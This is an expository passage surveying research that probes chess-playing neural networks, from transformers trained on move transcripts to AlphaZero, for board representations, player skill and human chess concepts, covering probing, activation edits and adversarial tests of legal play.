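Chess is a harder test than Othello for a network that sees only moves. A square can be empty or hold any of twelve kinds of piece, and a move's legality can depend on earlier events, such as whether the king has moved. Billions of chess games are also available online, enough to check whether a lack of training data explains why Othello-GPT represented the board less completely when trained on championship games.

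### Asking about the board through the notation

A year before the first Othello-GPT results, Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021), in *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, tested a transformer's ability to keep track of a game without examining its activations. They used transcripts in Universal Chess Interface (UCI) notation, which records the square a piece leaves and then the square where it lands. A bishop move from f1 to b5 is written f1b5 in UCI and Bb5 in standard chess notation. Each square is one token, so the network predicts a move in two steps. A researcher can supply the first square and use the network's prediction of the second as evidence of whether it has tracked which piece stands on the first.

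After the moves e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 b8c6 d2d4 h7h6, for example, White's bishop on f1 can go to e2, d3, c4, b5 or a6. The researcher adds the token f1 and looks at the most probable next token. A prediction of g1 would suggest that the network doesn't represent the piece as a bishop, because bishops can't move sideways. A prediction of g2 would suggest that it doesn't represent the white pawn there. Standard notation doesn't allow this test, because the prompt "B" could refer to either of White's bishops.

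Toshniwal and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer on up to 200,000 high-quality games and tested it on 1,000 positions reached after 51 to 100 moves, counting each player's moves separately. The table gives the percentage of prompts for which the model's top prediction was a legal square.

| Training games | Piece that the player moved next | Another piece that could move |
|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 74.0 | 65.5 |
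| 50,000 | 92.9 | 85.8 |
| 200,000 | 97.7 | 91.9 |

The scores in the last column may be lower because the prompt often concerns a piece that a good player had no reason to move, and the training games contain few pointless moves, rather than because the network has lost track of the piece. To test whether the network tracks where a piece is, separately from where it should go, the researchers trained another version on games in which a letter for the piece type preceded 15% of the moves. When they prompted this version with N, for knight, a correct answer was any square from which a knight could move. With 200,000 training games, it was right in 99.6% of cases even for types of piece other than the one the player moved next. This second test relies on changes to the training data as well as on prompting.

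### A board inside a network trained on human games

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, examined how networks store the pieces internally, which prompts don't show because they test only output. He trained two transformers on 16 million human games from the website Lichess, about 120 times as many as the human Othello games. One had 8 layers and 25 million parameters, and the other had 16 layers and 50 million. Both read standard notation one character at a time. This notation gave them less information than Toshniwal and colleagues' network received, because "Nf3" doesn't specify where the knight came from.

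The larger network made legal moves 99.8% of the time and the smaller one 99.6%. Against the weakest setting of the chess engine Stockfish, which has an Elo rating of about 1300, the larger network scored 64%, counting draws as half a win. In a sample of 100 of its games, every one differed from all the training games by the tenth turn, so the network was not replaying memorised games.

Karvonen then trained a linear probe for each square with 13 labels: empty, or one of six piece types in either colour. Following Nanda and colleagues' finding about "mine" and "yours", he fitted separate probes for White's and Black's turns. The best probes classified 99.6% of squares correctly in the larger network and 99.1% in the smaller one, compared with about 75% for the same probes on untrained networks. Training on human games can therefore produce a board representation that linear probes decode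 accurately. This supports Karvonen's view that the human Othello dataset was too small, though his experiment also differed from the Othello work in the game, the notation and the probe labels.

To test whether the network uses this board representation, Karvonen identified the piece the network was about to move and subtracted the probe's direction for that piece on that square from the residual stream, leaving the transcript unchanged. He then sampled five moves in each of 5,000 positions and checked whether they were legal on a board without the piece. For the larger network, the edit raised the share of legal moves on that board from 40.5% to 92.0%. Without the edit, the network often moved the missing piece.

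An edit that merely discouraged one move would also raise the score on this test, because most other moves remain legal after the piece disappears. But only 85.4% of the edited network's moves were legal on the original board, so at least 6.6% must have been legal only on the edited board, for example because another piece moved onto the vacated square. The edit changed which moves were available to other pieces, as expected if the network computes moves from this board.

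As in Othello-GPT, the effect of an edit depends on the layer. When Karvonen edited a single layer of the smaller network, the fifth layer gave the best result, with 85.5% legal moves. Editing the last layer gave 42.5%, hardly better than the 41.0% without an edit.

### An estimate of the players' skill

Karvonen used the Elo ratings recorded by Lichess to test whether the network represents player skill, which is absent from random Othello games. He trained a linear probe on activations between turns 25 and 35 to distinguish players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050. The probe was right 90.5% of the time on the larger network and 69.3% on an untrained one. The transcripts don't include ratings, so the network must have inferred the player's strength from the moves.

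The loss function rewards this inference. Let $h$ be the moves so far, $s$ the skill of the player to move and $y$ the next move. The best prediction is

$$p(y \mid h) = \sum_s p(s \mid h)\,p(y \mid h, s)$$

which weighs what players of each strength would do by how likely each strength is, given the moves so far. Suppose that half the players are strong and choose a certain move 90% of the time, while the other half are weak and choose it 30% of the time, and that everyone else's choice falls on one alternative. A network that can't tell the players apart does best by giving the move a probability of 60%, for an average loss of 0.67. If earlier moves reveal who is strong, the average loss falls to 0.47. The position alone doesn't provide this gain.

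AlphaZero has no such incentive. The same network and search choose the moves for both sides, so one player's earlier moves don't reveal whether that player is stronger or weaker than others. AlphaZero's strength changes over training, but its targets at any stage come from recent versions of a single player. This conclusion is an inference from the training procedure, not a probing result. Imitating a single engine or a random move generator would not create the incentive either, because it depends on a mixed population of players.

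Karvonen tested whether the skill estimate affects play. He averaged the network's activations over 2,000 games by strong players, subtracted their average over 2,000 games by weak players, and added a multiple of the difference, the *skill vector*, to the activations at every token. The table gives the network's scores, in percent, over 5,000 games against Stockfish's weakest setting.

| Network and starting position | No edit | Vector added | Vector subtracted |
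|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, normal start | 69.6 | 72.3 | 11.9 |
| 8 layers, normal start | 49.6 | 54.8 | 5.5 |
| 16 layers, after 20 random moves | 16.7 | 43.2 | 5.9 |
| 8 layers, after 20 random moves | 15.7 | 31.3 | 3.6 |

The vector raised the score by a factor of 2.6 only when the larger network started from a position created by 20 random moves. From the normal starting position, the gain was less than three percentage points. Karvonen attributes this to random moves looking like the play of a weak player, which leads the network to continue the game as a weak player would. His skill probe classified 99.4% of such games as low-skill. On this account, the vector restores ability the network already had but was not using. The large losses from subtracting the vector are weaker evidence about skill, because many kinds of damage would make a network play worse. Karvonen did check, however,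 that over 98% of the network's moves were still legal.

### Linear probes and sparse autoencoders as editing tools

A probe's direction for "white pawn on c2" may also contain traces of other facts that tend to occur with a pawn on c2. Karvonen noticed that deleting one pawn made the neighbouring pawns less distinct in the probe's output. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) might separate such facts more cleanly. It is a small network trained to reconstruct another network's activations $x$ from a long list of features $f(x)$, of which only a few are active at once. In its basic form it computes

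$$f(x) = \operatorname{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

and training minimises $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_1$. The first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises active features. Unlike a probe, an SAE learns without labels for the pieces on the board.

Davis and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches in the preprint *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, which has not been peer reviewed. They trained a 12-layer transformer on 94 million Lichess games in UCI notation, and its moves were legal 99.9% of the time. At each layer, they trained an SAE with 12,288 features on the 768-dimensional residual stream. They derived editing directions from linear probes on the residual stream, linear probes on the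 SAE's features, and the difference between average SAE features with and without a given piece.

In each test they deleted the piece on the square the network rated most probable and measured how much probability the network placed on tokens that were legal on the resulting board $B$:

$$P(\mathbf{y} \mid B) = \sum_{v \in G_B} y_v$$

where $\mathbf{y}$ is the network's output distribution and $G_B$ is the set of legal tokens. Edits with ordinary linear probes gave an average of 88.8%, and edits based on SAEs gave about 41%. The preprint's abstract calls these figures success rates, but they are average probabilities, and the network scored 41.0% on the same boards with no edit at all. The SAE edits therefore had almost no effect. A random vector of the same length as the linear probe's left the top prediction unchanged in 98.75% of cases, so the size of the edit doesn't explain the linear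 probe's success.

Davis and colleagues think the SAEs failed because nothing in their training favours features that correspond to single pieces on single squares. A feature that mixes unrelated facts is useful if it helps with reconstruction. The SAE features were also worse than ordinary linear probes for reading the board, at best matching their accuracy at layer 3.

In one example, the researchers moved pieces instead of deleting one. After e2e4 d7d5, the network gave 75.8% of its probability to capturing the pawn on d5 with the pawn on e4. They then edited the encoded board so that Black had pawns on d7 and e5 instead of d5 and e7, which blocks White's e4 pawn. After the edit, the network gave almost no probability to moving that pawn and 76% to moving the pawn on d2. Across all their tests, edits worked best between layers 3 and 7, while probe accuracy peaked at layers 7 and 8, a mismatch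 like the one in Othello-GPT.

### Different routes to the same position

If a network chooses moves using an internal representation of the board, two games that reach the same position by different move orders should produce similar activations. Davis and colleagues took 200,000 move sequences and selected positions that at least ten of them reached. At every layer, activations for the same position were more alike than activations for positions in general. The difference was roughly 0.5 to 1 standard deviations in the early layers and more than 5 in some of the deepest.

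They conclude that the network's representation of a position is independent of the path to it. Their test shows only that the representations are more alike than average, which leaves room for large differences. Games that reach the same position also tend to contain the same moves in a different order, so a network that stored only an unordered list of moves would probably pass the test too. Karvonen's skill probe is a reason to expect some dependence on the path, since a strong and a weak player can reach the same position in different ways.

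A stricter test examines what the network predicts after each sequence of moves. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proposed such a test for any domain with a finite set of states and fixed rules for moving between them. The test is based on the Myhill–Nerode theorem from formal language theory, under which two sequences lead to the same state exactly when they allow the same continuations. It uses two measures, which MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn't have a coherent understanding* describes in plain terms. *Sequence compression* measures whether the network treats two sequences that lead to the same state alike, and *sequence distinction* measures whether it separates sequences that lead to different states.

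Vafa and colleagues applied the measures to networks trained on Othello, logic puzzles and street navigation. In all three domains, the networks did well on existing tests of world models but were much less coherent on the new ones. According to *Large Language Models* (2024), the navigation network learned from 12.6 million New York taxi rides and accurately predicted the next turn on ordinary routes, but the street map the researchers reconstructed from its predictions bore no resemblance to Manhattan.

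### Forcing illegal moves

Applying these measures requires choosing how much probability a continuation needs to count as allowed by the network. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, avoided that choice by searching for legal move sequences after which a chess network chooses an illegal move. They call a network *sound* if its chosen move is legal after every legal sequence that has a legal continuation, so a single counterexample shows that a network is not sound.

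Researchers trained 24 transformers, each with 12 layers and 86 million parameters, one for each combination of six game collections and four training objectives. Three collections contained random legal games (500,000, 2 million and 10 million). The others contained 500,000 high-quality games, 8 million games by Stockfish against engines of varying strength, and 16 million Lichess games. The first objective was ordinary next-token prediction, and the second taught the network to spread probability evenly over all legal tokens. The other two combined each of these with a linear board probe trained together with the network.

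In every test game an adversary played White, using only legal moves, and the network played Black by always choosing its most probable move. The games began from 1,000 different ten-move openings from the training data. The adversaries chose White's moves in five ways:

- The *illegal-move oracle* looked one move ahead and picked the move after which the network gave the highest probability to an illegal reply.
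- The *board-state oracle* picked the move after which a board probe made the largest error.
- *Adversarial detours*, a method from Vafa and colleagues, picked the move the network considered least likely.
- A random player picked any legal move.
- A mild baseline picked the legal move the network considered most likely.

For most networks, at least one adversary succeeded in close to 100% of games. The table gives percentages for four networks trained on ordinary next-token prediction. The approximate values for Lichess follow from the changes Balogh and Jelasity report between two sets of tests.

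| Training games | Legal moves in ordinary games | Random player succeeds | Board-state oracle succeeds | Illegal-move oracle succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 random | 96.34 | 95.4 | 88.6 | 99.6 |
| 2 million random | 99.14 | 85.4 | 77.9 | 99.9 |
| 10 million random | 99.86 | 67.3 | 54.1 | 97.2 |
| 16 million Lichess | 99.85 | 10.7 | about 6 | about 39 |

Successes include both illegal moves and games in which the network wrongly predicted that the game was over. These wrong predictions made up about half of the illegal-move oracle's successes against the network trained on 10 million random games. For most of the other networks, illegal moves accounted for the large majority of successes.

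The Lichess network appears much more reliable than the others. Its moves are legal 99.85% of the time, so if errors were independent, it would make an illegal move in roughly 5% of ordinary games, assuming about 35 moves per player. Against the strongest adversary, it failed in 39% of games. Its resistance to adversaries also depends on familiar openings. When Balogh and Jelasity started the games with random legal moves, the illegal-move oracle succeeded 67% of the time after 20 such moves, 79% after 40 and 86% after 60. They suggest that a network trained on human games concentrates its probability on a few sensible moves and so tends to steer games back towards familiar positions. If so, legal play in those positions is weak evidence that the network has learned the general rules.

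Training on the full set of legal moves made the networks take longer to fail, but it did not make them sound. Many of the failures came soon after move 150, the length of the longest training games. A network that computed legal moves only from the current board would not be expected to fail at a particular move number. Some of the near-perfect success rates against these networks therefore reflect games longer than any in training. A second set of 24 networks with a different transformer design, LLaMA, had the same weaknesses.

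### Whether the network plays from the board a probe finds

Balogh and Jelasity also conclude that, in most of their networks, the board a probe extracts has no causal role in predicting moves. This seems to contradict the successful edits.

Their first argument is that the board-state oracle was a weak adversary. It steered games into positions where the probe made many more errors, yet the network often kept playing legal moves. When the network did make an illegal move, that move was usually illegal on the probe's board too. For the networks trained by next-token prediction on the three largest collections, only 14% to 19% of these illegal moves would have been legal on the board the probe reported, so errors in that board can't explain the rest.

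Balogh and Jelasity also trained the probe together with the network. This raised the probe's accuracy to almost 100% on the large collections but hardly changed the network's resistance to attack. Against the network trained on 10 million random games, the illegal-move oracle succeeded in 97.6% of games with joint training and 97.2% without it. They also compared the change in the final activations that would improve the board probe with the change that would improve move prediction. The two directions were almost perpendicular in every network, which suggests that the probe and the move predictor rely on separate parts of the final activations.

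However, all of these probes read the last layer, while the successful edits act on earlier ones. Karvonen's edits to the last layer also had almost no effect, although editing the middle layers of the same network readily changed its moves. As in Othello-GPT, a board representation in the last layer can be left over from earlier computation that used it. The results are good evidence that the board in the last layer does not control the next move, but they don't rule out a causal role for the board in the middle layers. Editing the middle layers while running the same adversaries against the networks would test this more directly.

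### Accurate squares and legal games

The probes in these studies cover only the 64 squares. A chess program must also track whose turn it is, which castling moves are still allowed and whether a pawn can capture *en passant*, a special capture available for only one turn. Walker and Lyons (2026), in *CHESS-WORLD-MODEL*, built a benchmark that includes all of this, plus two move counters. Their networks train on 10 million Lichess games and must output the complete state, 75 labels in total, after every move. Because the networks are trained directly on the board state, the benchmark measures how well an architecture can learn to track chess when that is its only task, not what emerges from predicting moves.

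Walker and Lyons tested the networks on human games, on random legal games cut to the same lengths as the human ones, and on full-length random games, which last 328 moves on average compared with 69. Their largest transformer, with about 37 million parameters, produced these results:

| Test games | Single labels correct | Complete states correct | Whole games without an error |
|---|---|---|---|
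| Human | 100.00% | 99.96% | 99.61% |
| Random, human lengths | 99.96% | 97.38% | 76.62% |
| Random, full length | 99.33% | 72.93% | 4.87% |

Every individual move in the random games also appeared in the training data, so the errors come from unfamiliar sequences and positions. Some of these errors have little effect on which moves are legal. In the full-length games, all 64 squares were correct in 81.25% of states, and mistakes in the move counters explain much of the gap between that figure and the 72.93% of states that were completely correct. Recurrent networks, which update a stored state after each move, were much more accurate than transformers at small sizes. At the largest size, the best recurrent network, Mamba-3, got only 81.13% of complete states right in full-length random games.

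Accuracy measured on human games can therefore miss errors that occur in unusual games. Karvonen's 99.6% accuracy is an average over squares in ordinary games. A network with that score can still play legally almost all the time, because whether its chosen move is legal usually depends on only some of the squares.

A network can also make illegal moves when a probe recovers the board almost perfectly. For Balogh and Jelasity's Lichess network with the jointly trained probe, the board decoded from the final layer was right on 99.99% of occupied squares in ordinary games, but the illegal-move oracle still defeated the network in about 35% of games. Common errors across their networks included moving a piece that was blocked or that could not stop a check. A network can make these errors even with a perfect list of pieces if it misapplies the rules. A high probe score shows only that a linear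 function can recover most squares at that layer, in positions like those in the test set. The network may not use those squares to choose a move, and the move may still be illegal.

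## Human chess concepts in AlphaZero

The chess transformers learned from human games, so any human concepts they encode could come from imitation. AlphaZero learned from self-play, without human games, so if it encodes concepts such as king safety or a threat of checkmate, imitation can't be the reason. McGrath and colleagues chose to study AlphaZero for this reason. Earlier examples of human concepts in neural networks came mostly from image classifiers and language models, which learn from data that people produced and, for classifiers, from categories that people chose.

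### Probing every block throughout training

AlphaZero's network has 20 blocks. Each one outputs 256 numbers for every square of the board, or 16,384 activations in all. A block adds its own computation to the activations it receives:

$$z^{l} = \operatorname{ReLU}\big(z^{l-1} + g^{l}(z^{l-1})\big)$$

Here $g^l$ consists of two convolutions, each of which updates a square using only that square and its immediate neighbours. Information therefore travels at most two squares per block, so it takes three or four blocks to represent a bishop's attack from one corner of the board to the opposite one. The policy and value heads both take the output of block 20 as input. McGrath and colleagues trained the network for a million steps, saved copies along the way, and studied the network without its search.

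Many of their concepts came from Stockfish 8, a version of the engine that scores positions with formulas written by people. It scores material, mobility, king safety, threats, space and passed pawns (pawns that no enemy pawn can stop), then combines these scores into a total. Most of the scores are White's value minus Black's. The researchers wrote another 116 concepts for more specific patterns, such as pins, forks and pawn formations. Some of these are yes-or-no questions, such as whether the side to move can capture the opponent's queen.

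The researchers took positions from 100,000 human games in the ChessBase archive. After removing duplicates, they used 100,000 positions to train each probe for a concept that varies by degree, 30,000 to tune it and 30,000 to test it. For yes-or-no concepts they balanced positive and negative examples, which left as few as 50,363 training positions for rare concepts. They used the same human positions for every saved network. If they had used positions from each network's own games, a change in probe accuracy could have come from the positions instead of the network.

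For each concept, block and saved network, they fitted a separate linear probe by minimising

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n}\big(w^{\top}z_n + b - c_n\big)^2 + \lambda\lVert w\rVert_1 + \lambda|b|$$

where $z_n$ is the block's activations for position $n$ and $c_n$ is the value of the concept. The first term is the average squared error. The second adds up the absolute sizes of the weights, and this *L1 penalty* drives most of them to exactly zero, so that the probe is less likely to fit accidental patterns in its training positions.

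They scored the probes on the test positions with the coefficient of determination:

$$r^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_m (c_m - \hat{c}_m)^2}{\sum_m (c_m - \bar{c})^2}$$

Here $\hat{c}_m$ is the probe's prediction and $\bar{c}$ is the average value of the concept. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0. For yes-or-no concepts, the score is twice the probe's accuracy minus one, so random guessing also scores 0.

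As controls, McGrath and colleagues ran the same regression on the raw input and on random targets. The peer-reviewed version, published in 2022, also lists the untrained network as a baseline. They report that the regression on random targets scored zero everywhere, as any probe must when the test positions are given new random values.

*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* presents the results for each concept in a *what-when-where plot*, a surface with training steps along one axis, depth in the network along another and the probe's score as the height. The edge at depth zero shows the probe's score on the raw input, and the edge at step zero shows its score on the untrained network. If the network learns a concept during training, the surface rises away from both edges.

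### What the probes recovered

The Stockfish total score is among the most complex concepts on the list because it combines all the others from Stockfish. Probes on the early networks predicted it poorly, but their accuracy began to rise substantially after 16,000 training steps. From 64,000 steps on, $r^2$ exceeded 0.75 after ten blocks, and it levelled off at about 128,000 steps. For many other concepts, accuracy began to rise at around 32,000 steps. Within the trained network, accuracy typically rose over the first ten blocks and then stayed flat. McGrath and colleagues infer that the later blocks either select moves or compute features missing from their list.

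Not every concept followed this pattern:

| Concept | How well probes recover it from the trained network |
|---|---|
| Stockfish total score | Improves over the first ten blocks, then levels off |
| Side to move is in check, or can capture the queen | Improves over the first blocks |
| Opponent threatens checkmate in one move | Improves throughout the network |
| Stockfish scores for threats and imbalance | Best in early blocks, much worse in late ones |
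| Number of pieces one side has | Almost perfect everywhere, including the input |
| Number of pawns on squares of the bishop's colour | Poor everywhere |

McGrath and colleagues claimed, based on the checkmate result, that the network looks at least one move ahead. Telling whether the opponent threatens mate requires considering the opponent's possible moves and whether the king could escape each of them. The policy loss encourages looking ahead, since its targets come from a search over future moves. But the probe can't show whether the network works through the opponent's moves or recognises common mating patterns. In the 2022 version, they more cautiously describe one-step planning as "arguably" encoded. Causal tests on a Leela Chess Zero network have since addressed look-ahead more directly.

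Some concepts fade in late blocks, so examining only the last block would miss much of what the network computed earlier. The network may use these concepts in an intermediate calculation and then discard them, or it may keep them in a form that a linear probe can't read. Stockfish's material score also became harder to recover from late blocks after 100,000 training steps. This score combines a piece count with adjustments for the position, and McGrath and colleagues take the decline as a sign that AlphaZero values material differently from Stockfish.

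Linear probes easily recovered each side's piece count from the raw input, but they could predict the difference between the two counts only after AlphaZero had been trained, and they did so better in deeper blocks. This happened even though the difference is also a linear function of the input. McGrath and colleagues explain that the penalty on the probe's weights allowed it to use only part of the input. The improvement with depth therefore shows that the network gathers the material balance into fewer activations, not that it computes something a linear function of the input could not.

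The same penalty may explain why some pawn concepts were hard to find. The board usually has more pawns than any other piece, so a probe for pawns needs many weights. A low score for one of these concepts is weak evidence that the network lacks it.

McGrath and colleagues trained a second network from a different random start and repeated the whole analysis to find out how much the results depended on one training run. The probes showed concepts developing very similarly in both networks, but AlphaZero's choice of moves was less stable across runs. After the opening moves of the Ruy Lopez (e4 e5, Nf3 Nc6, Bb5), Black has two main replies that experts consider about equally good, and each of four training runs ended with most of the probability on one of them. Two runs gave the knight move Nf6 a probability of 92.8% and 88.9%, while the other two gave the pawn move a6 89.2% and 85.8%.

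### Concepts, the value head and the order of learning

To see how the concepts relate to the value head, McGrath and colleagues reversed the regression and predicted the value estimate from a vector $c$ of human concepts:

$$\hat{v} = \tanh(w^{\top}c + b)$$

The tanh function keeps the prediction between −1 and 1, the range of the value estimate. When $c$ contained only the differences in the number of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens, the weights gave each piece a value relative to a pawn. After 128,000 steps, these values were close to the ones in chess books.

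When $c$ contained Stockfish's broader concepts, material and space were the first to have weights distinguishable from zero, at 2,000 steps. King safety, threats and mobility followed after 8,000 steps, but their weights became substantial only from 32,000 steps on, when probes also began to recover many concepts well. *Imbalance*, Stockfish's adjustment for particular combinations of pieces, ended with a weight close to zero. Probes could recover it from early blocks but not from the last one, which is consistent with it having no direct role in the value estimate. These correlations between concepts and an output don't show that the network computes its estimate from the concepts.

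AlphaZero's opening moves changed over the same period. For the first 25,000 training steps, the policy head gave all 20 possible first moves roughly equal probability. Within about another 10,000 steps, it had learned e4 as a sensible first move. Between 25,000 and 60,000 steps, the combined probability of four common replies to e4 rose from 20%, their share under random choice, to 80%. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network must learn something about material and mobility before it can tell good openings from bad ones.

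Before he saw the other results, Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the researchers, studied games between networks saved at different points in training. He judged that the network at 16,000 steps evaluated material only crudely, while the one at 32,000 steps evaluated it soundly. The later network won all 100 games between the two. By 64,000 steps, he judged, the main improvement was in king safety. This order agrees with the order in which the concepts gained weight in the value regression.

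AlphaZero began training by playing every first move and then narrowed its choice, whereas the earliest recorded human games nearly all open with e4 and later players added alternatives. The entropy of AlphaZero's first-move distribution, which measures how widely probability is spread over the options, fell from 4.32 bits to an average of 2.86. For recorded human play, it rose from 0.33 bits in the games before 1800 to 1.87 at the end of the twentieth century. Many human chess concepts can therefore emerge from self-play even though the network's openings developed differently from people's. McGrath and colleagues point out that the comparison is uneven, because the human records mostly come from strong players, while AlphaZero's include games from early in its training.

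### When White can take the queen

McGrath and colleagues also examined the largest errors made by a probe on block 10 of the final network that predicted Stockfish's total score. They selected the 0.05% of test positions with the largest squared errors, about 15 positions. In 12 of them, the probe's prediction favoured White more than Stockfish's score did, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen.

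The likely reason is that the two engines search differently. Suppose Black has just captured White's queen with its own queen, and White can recapture. A count of the pieces puts White a queen behind, although White's next move restores the balance. Stockfish's search continues through exchanges like this before it applies the evaluation formula, so the formula doesn't need to account for the recapture. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange and evaluate the position with the network, whose estimate will be poor unless it takes the recapture into account.

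AlphaZero's value head is trained to predict who wins the game, and a queen that is about to be captured contributes little to that prediction. A probe that reads AlphaZero's activations would therefore tend to give a score that already accounts for the capture, even though the probe's labels came from Stockfish.

This was the first combination of concept, block and saved network that the researchers tried, and they didn't tune the cutoff, so they did not search for a striking example. The result covers only a small set of positions for one concept, but it shows that a probe's errors can be informative. If the network values a position differently from the labels, an $r^2$ below 1 may reflect that difference rather than a gap in the network's knowledge.

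### The researchers' own caveats

McGrath and colleagues warn that, because their evidence is correlational, a probe for a concept may have found another property that usually accompanies it. Testing the probe on new positions shows that the association holds beyond the training set, but doesn't identify which of the two properties the network represents.

In Othello-GPT, researchers could address this problem by editing one disc and leaving the others alone. Chess concepts are harder to separate. If a queen shields its own king from an attack, moving the queen out of danger exposes the king to check, so researchers can't change whether the queen can be captured without also changing whether the king is in check. Editing the activations leaves the position itself unchanged, but it may produce a combination of activations that never occurs in normal use, and the later blocks might then not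 compute anything meaningful.

Many Stockfish concepts also involve judgement. The threats score depends on which threats exist and how much each is worth, so a low $r^2$ could mean that AlphaZero doesn't detect the threats or that it weighs them differently. The high scores for specific threats, such as capturing the queen, favour the second explanation. Stockfish's formulas also differ from those of other engines and from any grandmaster's opinion. No particular value of $r^2$ establishes that a network has a concept. McGrath and colleagues trust sharp rises in $r^2$ during training or across blocks more than any single score.

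The probing results come only from self-play networks. They show that human chess concepts can become decodable without training on human games. Finding out whether a network trained to predict human moves would encode these concepts better or worse would require running the same probes on both kinds of network.

### Smaller boards and a public network

DeepMind has not released AlphaZero's weights, so outside researchers can't repeat the analysis on the same network. Hammersborg and Strümke (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning in an Adaptable Chess Environment for Detecting Human-understandable Concepts*, trained their own self-play agents on versions of chess with 4×5 and 6×6 boards. They probed for a material advantage, a threat of checkmate, an available capture of the opponent's queen, and check. Since no archive of human games exists for these boards, they generated positions from games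 between saved versions of the agents, with 250,000 positive and 250,000 negative examples for each concept.

In the 4×5 agent, material became decodable first, followed by the queen capture after about 30 of the 100 training rounds and the checkmate threat after about 50. The probe for check stayed weak throughout, even though the agent drew almost all its practice games, which is the correct result on this board with perfect play. An agent can evidently play well without a clear linear signal for being in check.

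In the 6×6 agent, probes could detect both material advantage and a checkmate threat before training. Hammersborg and Strümke attribute this to the network's larger size and to its *skip connections*, which carry each block's input forward unchanged alongside what the block computes. Someone who probed only the trained agent could have wrongly concluded that it learned these two concepts during training.

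Hammersborg and Strümke then studied full-sized chess in *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents* (2023). They used networks from Leela Chess Zero, a volunteer project that reproduces AlphaZero's training method and publishes its networks. They probed 12 saved networks from the T30 family, which has AlphaZero's 20-block design, for eight concepts, plus a set of random labels as a control. The plots closely resembled those for AlphaZero. Check became strongly decodable first, soon followed by threats to either side's queen. Pawn concepts were clearer in earlier blocks than in later ones.

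The resemblance was judged by eye from the plots, because training steps in the two projects don't correspond. Even so, the resemblance makes it unlikely that McGrath and colleagues' main findings were peculiar to one private system. But both projects used self-play and nearly the same architecture, so the agreement can't show whether self-play or the architecture produces the concepts.

### Finding concepts without human labels

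These probes can find only concepts that somebody has already defined. McGrath and colleagues made a first attempt to find others by splitting AlphaZero's activations into recurring patterns without using labels, but left most of the patterns in the later blocks unexplained. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) set out to find concepts in AlphaZero that people lack, and then to teach them to people. They published a peer-reviewed version in 2025 as *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*.

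Their method uses the search as well as the network. From a given position, the search prefers one line of play and rejects others. Let $z_t^{+}$ be a layer's activations $t$ moves into the preferred line and $z_t^{-}$ its activations at the same point in a rejected one. The method looks for a direction $v$ along which the preferred line always scores at least as high:

$$\min \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v^{\top} z_t^{+} \ge v^{\top} z_t^{-} \;\text{ for all } t \le T$$

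If the plan is to prevent something, such as the loss of a piece, the inequality is reversed. Setting every entry of $v$ to zero trivially satisfies the inequality, so a working version needs some margin between the two sides. To narrow the solutions further, the researchers added rejected lines that branch off from the preferred line at later moves. They ignored pairs of lines that the search rated about equally, because the choice between them might be arbitrary.

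Schut and colleagues first tested the optimisation on single positions with human labels. In the last layer that the two heads share, the inequalities held in 99% of held-out cases for individual pieces, 92% for themes from a collection of strategic puzzles, and 76% for Stockfish's concepts. About ten examples were often enough for individual pieces.

They also tested whether such vectors influence AlphaZero's moves, using an intervention:

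$$\tilde{z} = (1-\alpha)\,z + \alpha\beta\,\frac{\lVert z\rVert}{\lVert v\rVert}\,v$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the size of the change. Each strategic theme had 100 puzzles with known solutions. Adding a theme's vector could make the policy choose the solution more often, and vectors with higher accuracy on held-out positions gave larger improvements. This result goes beyond McGrath and colleagues' correlations because it links a direction in the activations to a change in play. But the test used human-defined themes, so it doesn't show that the newly discovered vectors influence play in the same way.

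### Selecting for teachable and new concepts

Schut and colleagues favoured advanced ideas by starting from positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves. They chose which layers to search by comparing the network's activations on 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from grandmaster games. In the last shared layer, activations spanned 8,269 dimensions for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the human games, although the inputs were almost equally varied (728 and 730). They treat the span as a rough proxy for the number of concepts. The gap could also arise because the network learned from games like AlphaZero's own and so responds to them in more varied ways.

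The search produced many vectors, some of which represented familiar ideas or applied to only one position. The researchers first filtered them by testing whether another network could learn each concept. For each vector, they collected example positions, called *prototypes*, where the preferred line satisfied the inequalities. As the student, they used the most recent earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same best move as the final version in fewer than 20% of these positions. This requirement alone eliminated 97.6% of the concepts. They then trained the student to match the final network's move probabilities on some prototypes and tested it on the rest.

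Students trained on prototypes improved faster than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, they performed as well on the concept as self-play does after 10,000 to 250,000 training steps. However, they also improved more than the other students when tested on random positions, so the prototypes may be good training material in general, in addition to teaching one particular concept.

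The second filter measured novelty. Let $u_i^{h}$ be the main directions in which activations vary over human games, and $u_i^{a}$ the corresponding directions for AlphaZero's games. The score compares how well $k$ directions from each set can reconstruct the concept vector:

$$\min_{\beta}\Big\lVert v - \sum_{i=1}^{k}\beta_i u_i^{h}\Big\rVert^2 \;-\; \min_{\gamma}\Big\lVert v - \sum_{i=1}^{k}\gamma_i u_i^{a}\Big\rVert^2$$

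A positive score means AlphaZero's directions give the better reconstruction. Schut and colleagues kept a vector only if its score was positive for every $k$ they tried, which removed 27.1% of the remaining vectors. Fewer than 2% of the original concepts passed both filters. The score compares the network's encodings of two collections of games, so a vector could pass even if grandmasters know the idea but rarely get the chance to play it.

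### Teaching four grandmasters

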